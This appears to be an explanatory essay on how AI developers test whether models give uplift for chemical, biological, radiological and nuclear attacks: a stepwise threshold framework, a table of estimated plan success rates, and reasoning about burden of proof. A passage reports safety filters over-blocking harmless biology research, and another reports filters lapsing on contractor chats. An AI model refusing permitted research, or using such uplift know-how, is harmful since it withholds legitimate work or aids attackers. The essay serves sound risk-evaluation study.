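There appears to be no published case of a tabletop exercise leading a company to set or move a threshold, or to decide that a model had crossed one. The same is true of the exercises in Munich, RAND's "Day After" games and the CSIS game for lawmakers. Anthropic's list of what its risk reports must contain includes capability evaluations by the company and outsiders, along with any other evidence it considered, but does not name tabletop exercises. Companies may use such exercises privately, but outsiders cannot then check what they concluded.

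### The threshold exceedance framework, step by step

Gupta and colleagues' "threshold exceedance" framework turns a vague question, whether a model provides uplift, into separate tests with limits fixed in advance. It works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people with some relevant training but no completed degree in the field. The nuclear scenario has no minimum, because basic physics courses teach little about smuggling nuclear material.
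2. They define the attack, including its stages, the attacker's budget and a goal of at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario instead ends when the material reaches another country.
3. They test for material uplift, using the rule that AI must significantly improve the same measure both for people who write a new plan and for people who revise an old one.
4. Experts judge the model's instruction. At least 10% of the ratings must put it at the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.
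5. The organisers search the conversations for technical instructions. More than 70% of the plans written with AI must have involved some.
6. Experts estimate each plan's chance of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties. The organisers take the lower of the scientists' and security specialists' averages and compare it with a limit based on past plots.
7. If a model exceeds all the limits, the organisers conclude that it provides uplift. The developer then adds safeguards and repeats the test before release.

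The table shows the Amazon results, with the limits in brackets.

| Weapon | Material uplift? | Expert-level instruction (10%) | Technical instructions (70%) | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 97.8% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 96% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 96% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
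| Nuclear | No | 26% | 97% | 8% (17%) | – |

The model exceeded both instruction limits for every weapon, so the outcome depended on the limits for material uplift and estimated chances of success. Only the radiological plans exceeded those.

The limits for the chance of success are hard to defend. Gupta and colleagues based them on how often past plots had succeeded. Attackers had used the agent in 214 of 387 known chemical plots (about 55%) but in only three of 42 radiological plots (7%). A model whose chemical plans had a 50% chance of delivery would therefore stay below the limit, while one whose radiological plans had an 8% chance would exceed it. This makes little sense if the aim is to prevent harm. The test also lacks a comparison with plans written without AI, which might exceed the limit too.

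The limit for radiological mass casualties also rests on very little data. None of the 42 plots caused 100 casualties, but one caused 50, and Gupta and colleagues treated that one in 42, or 2%, as a reasonable upper bound. However, zero successes in 42 plots are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The 4% limit for biological weapons is easier to defend, because zero successes in 89 plots are compatible with a true rate of up to only about 3.3%.

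Other companies could not simply adopt the rule that a model must exceed every limit. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison of safety policies, only Amazon's sets the limit at AI that helps people produce and deploy such weapons reliably. Anthropic asks whether a model would "significantly help" them. A model could do that by slightly raising a very low chance of success, yet remain below Amazon's limit.

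After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. In follow-up testing, the model no longer exceeded the limits. But Gupta and colleagues describe the original result as only slightly above them. If a model's true effect is exactly at a limit, a repeat test will fall below it at least half the time even if nobody changes the model. Amazon could have separated the effect of its safeguards from chance by giving some participants in the second test the original model. Amazon's exercise is still the most complete published example of organisers setting limits, finding a problem, responding and testing again.

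### Four uses for exercises

Companies could use exercises to choose which threats to consider, to set the threshold, to judge whether a model has reached it and to rehearse what happens next. These uses need different kinds of evidence.

Exercises are good for suggesting threats. The experts in the CSET workshop, for example, thought attackers were more likely to tamper with a disease-surveillance system than to use AI to design a pathogen. A company could add that possibility to the threats it tests for after a single exercise, because the main downside is some extra work. But removing a threat because players did not think of it would be a mistake.

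Setting a threshold requires judging how much added harm is too much. Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain attack, and each success kills 50. A government that would accept at most one added death a year should act once AI raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, which is 1 ÷ (10 × 50). If 100 people a year tried, the limit would fall to 0.02 points. An exercise cannot establish how many people will try, and forecasters disagreed widely about how laboratory results translate into outbreak risk. Officials in an exercise can discuss how much risk they would accept in exchange for scientific progress, as RAND's players did, though a survey of people outside the exercise could help check their answers.

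A tabletop exercise should carry no weight in judging whether a model has reached a threshold, because the organisers usually decide what the AI can do. A planning trial can carry some weight. If novices with a model write plans with far fewer serious errors than novices without it, that is a reason to worry about the model, even though nobody has carried out the plans. A small difference is weaker evidence, since the trial may have been too small or the model may have refused to help. METR similarly thinks that laboratory trials may deserve more weight than other tests but should not replace them. It also recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to action.

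Exercises are most useful for rehearsing a company's response, because the company can use its own staff, systems and rules. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters did not cover exchanges with contractors for 11 months. An exercise that followed one suspicious request from a contractor's screen to the person responsible for acting on it might have exposed this gap much sooner. It would not have needed a realistic attacker or an estimate of uplift.

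Companies can also practise making the decision itself. OpenAI announced its finding about Critical cyber capabilities within a day of reaching it. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must also approve a risk report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. An exercise could show how long that approval takes, who may restrict a model in the meantime and what the company would tell its customers.

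### How far should one result change an estimate?

RAND's 2023 exercise can show how to weigh a single planning result. Teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without it, with a standard error of 0.46. The calculation below uses the t distribution, which allows for the small number of teams (here with about 9.5 degrees of freedom). A result like RAND's is about 17 times likelier if AI had no effect than if it added one point, but only about three times likelier than if it added half a point. These figures are likelihood ratios, and they change a person's odds by simple division:

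> new odds that AI has the effect = old odds ÷ likelihood ratio

Someone who thought a one-point effect and no effect equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1. After RAND's result, those odds are 1 to 17, so the one-point effect has a probability of about 6%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points, and each column compares one possible effect with no effect.

| Probability before the result | After it, for a one-point effect | After it, for a half-point effect |
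|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |
| 90% | 35% | 75% |

A person who was almost sure that AI added half a point should still think it likely after seeing RAND's result.

Even these changes apply only to the two models that RAND tested, with the safeguards they had in summer 2023. To learn about a newer model, one has to ask how closely its effect is tied to theirs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a 2026 model adds one point and a 50% chance that it adds nothing. They also believe that if the new model adds a point, there is only a 10% chance that the 2023 models did too, and a 90% chance that those models added nothing. If the new model adds nothing, they assume that the older ones added nothing either. RAND's result is then only about 1.1 times likelier if the new model has no effect:

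> 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.1

The probability that the new model adds a point falls only from 50% to about 48%, so a company that cited RAND's study as evidence about a model released in December 2026 would have learned almost nothing about it.

### Who should have to prove what?

People can agree on these probabilities and still disagree about safeguards because they weigh the possible mistakes differently. If a company thinks leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one, it should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%, or 1 in 21. If it thinks the first mistake is only five times as bad, the threshold is about 17%. A 6% chance would justify safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

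The argument for precaution is that it is easier to find danger through testing than to establish safety. According to Zhang, Anthropic warned in February 2026 that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Precaution also gives companies a reason to pay for more precise studies. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, a company could run a study as small as RAND's, find no significant uplift and release the model. If the company has to show that a large effect is unlikely, an imprecise study counts against it.

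Sceptics reply that this standard can justify almost any safeguard, because nobody can rule out every imagined attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and concluded that they did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. One of these studies was a classroom exercise in which three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to look for ways to cause a pandemic. Its organisers warned that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. Peppin and colleagues rightly treat this as weak evidence. They also want risk assessments to cover the whole path to an attack, including materials and laboratory skill, which planning exercises mostly leave out.

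Their own conclusion had a similar weakness. They took the lack of a significant effect in RAND's and OpenAI's studies as evidence that AI did not meaningfully increase risk, but those studies were too small to show that. Their review still supports doing better studies, but it is out of date on what models can do because it predates Anthropic's larger planning gains and several generations of models.

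Safeguards do block useful work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many had affected harmless work. The company continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where useful and dangerous research overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A filter that stopped such work would mean fewer new medicines, and nobody would see that loss in an exercise about terrorists.

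The standard of proof can therefore depend on the safeguard. METR distinguishes between when a company should start building safeguards and when it must have them working reliably. A plausible threat identified in an exercise is enough reason to start building, because early versions take months to develop, and testing improves them. Blocking a whole field of research requires much better evidence, including a comparison with what attackers could do without the model. Companies can also restrict some users more than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms, Fable with strong safeguards for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations.

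It also matters whether the developer can reverse its decision to release a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem for models that companies run on their own servers, because small incidents will probably alert them before large ones occur. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks, which are frequent, than for biological weapons, where the first incident anyone notices could already be a catastrophe. The argument does not apply to models that people can download. Zhang notes that a developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, so the developer would need strong evidence of safety before release.

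Anthropic took a precaution with a much greater downside at the end of November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development. It can reverse a pause if later tests are reassuring, but until then people lose whatever benefits the new models would have brought.
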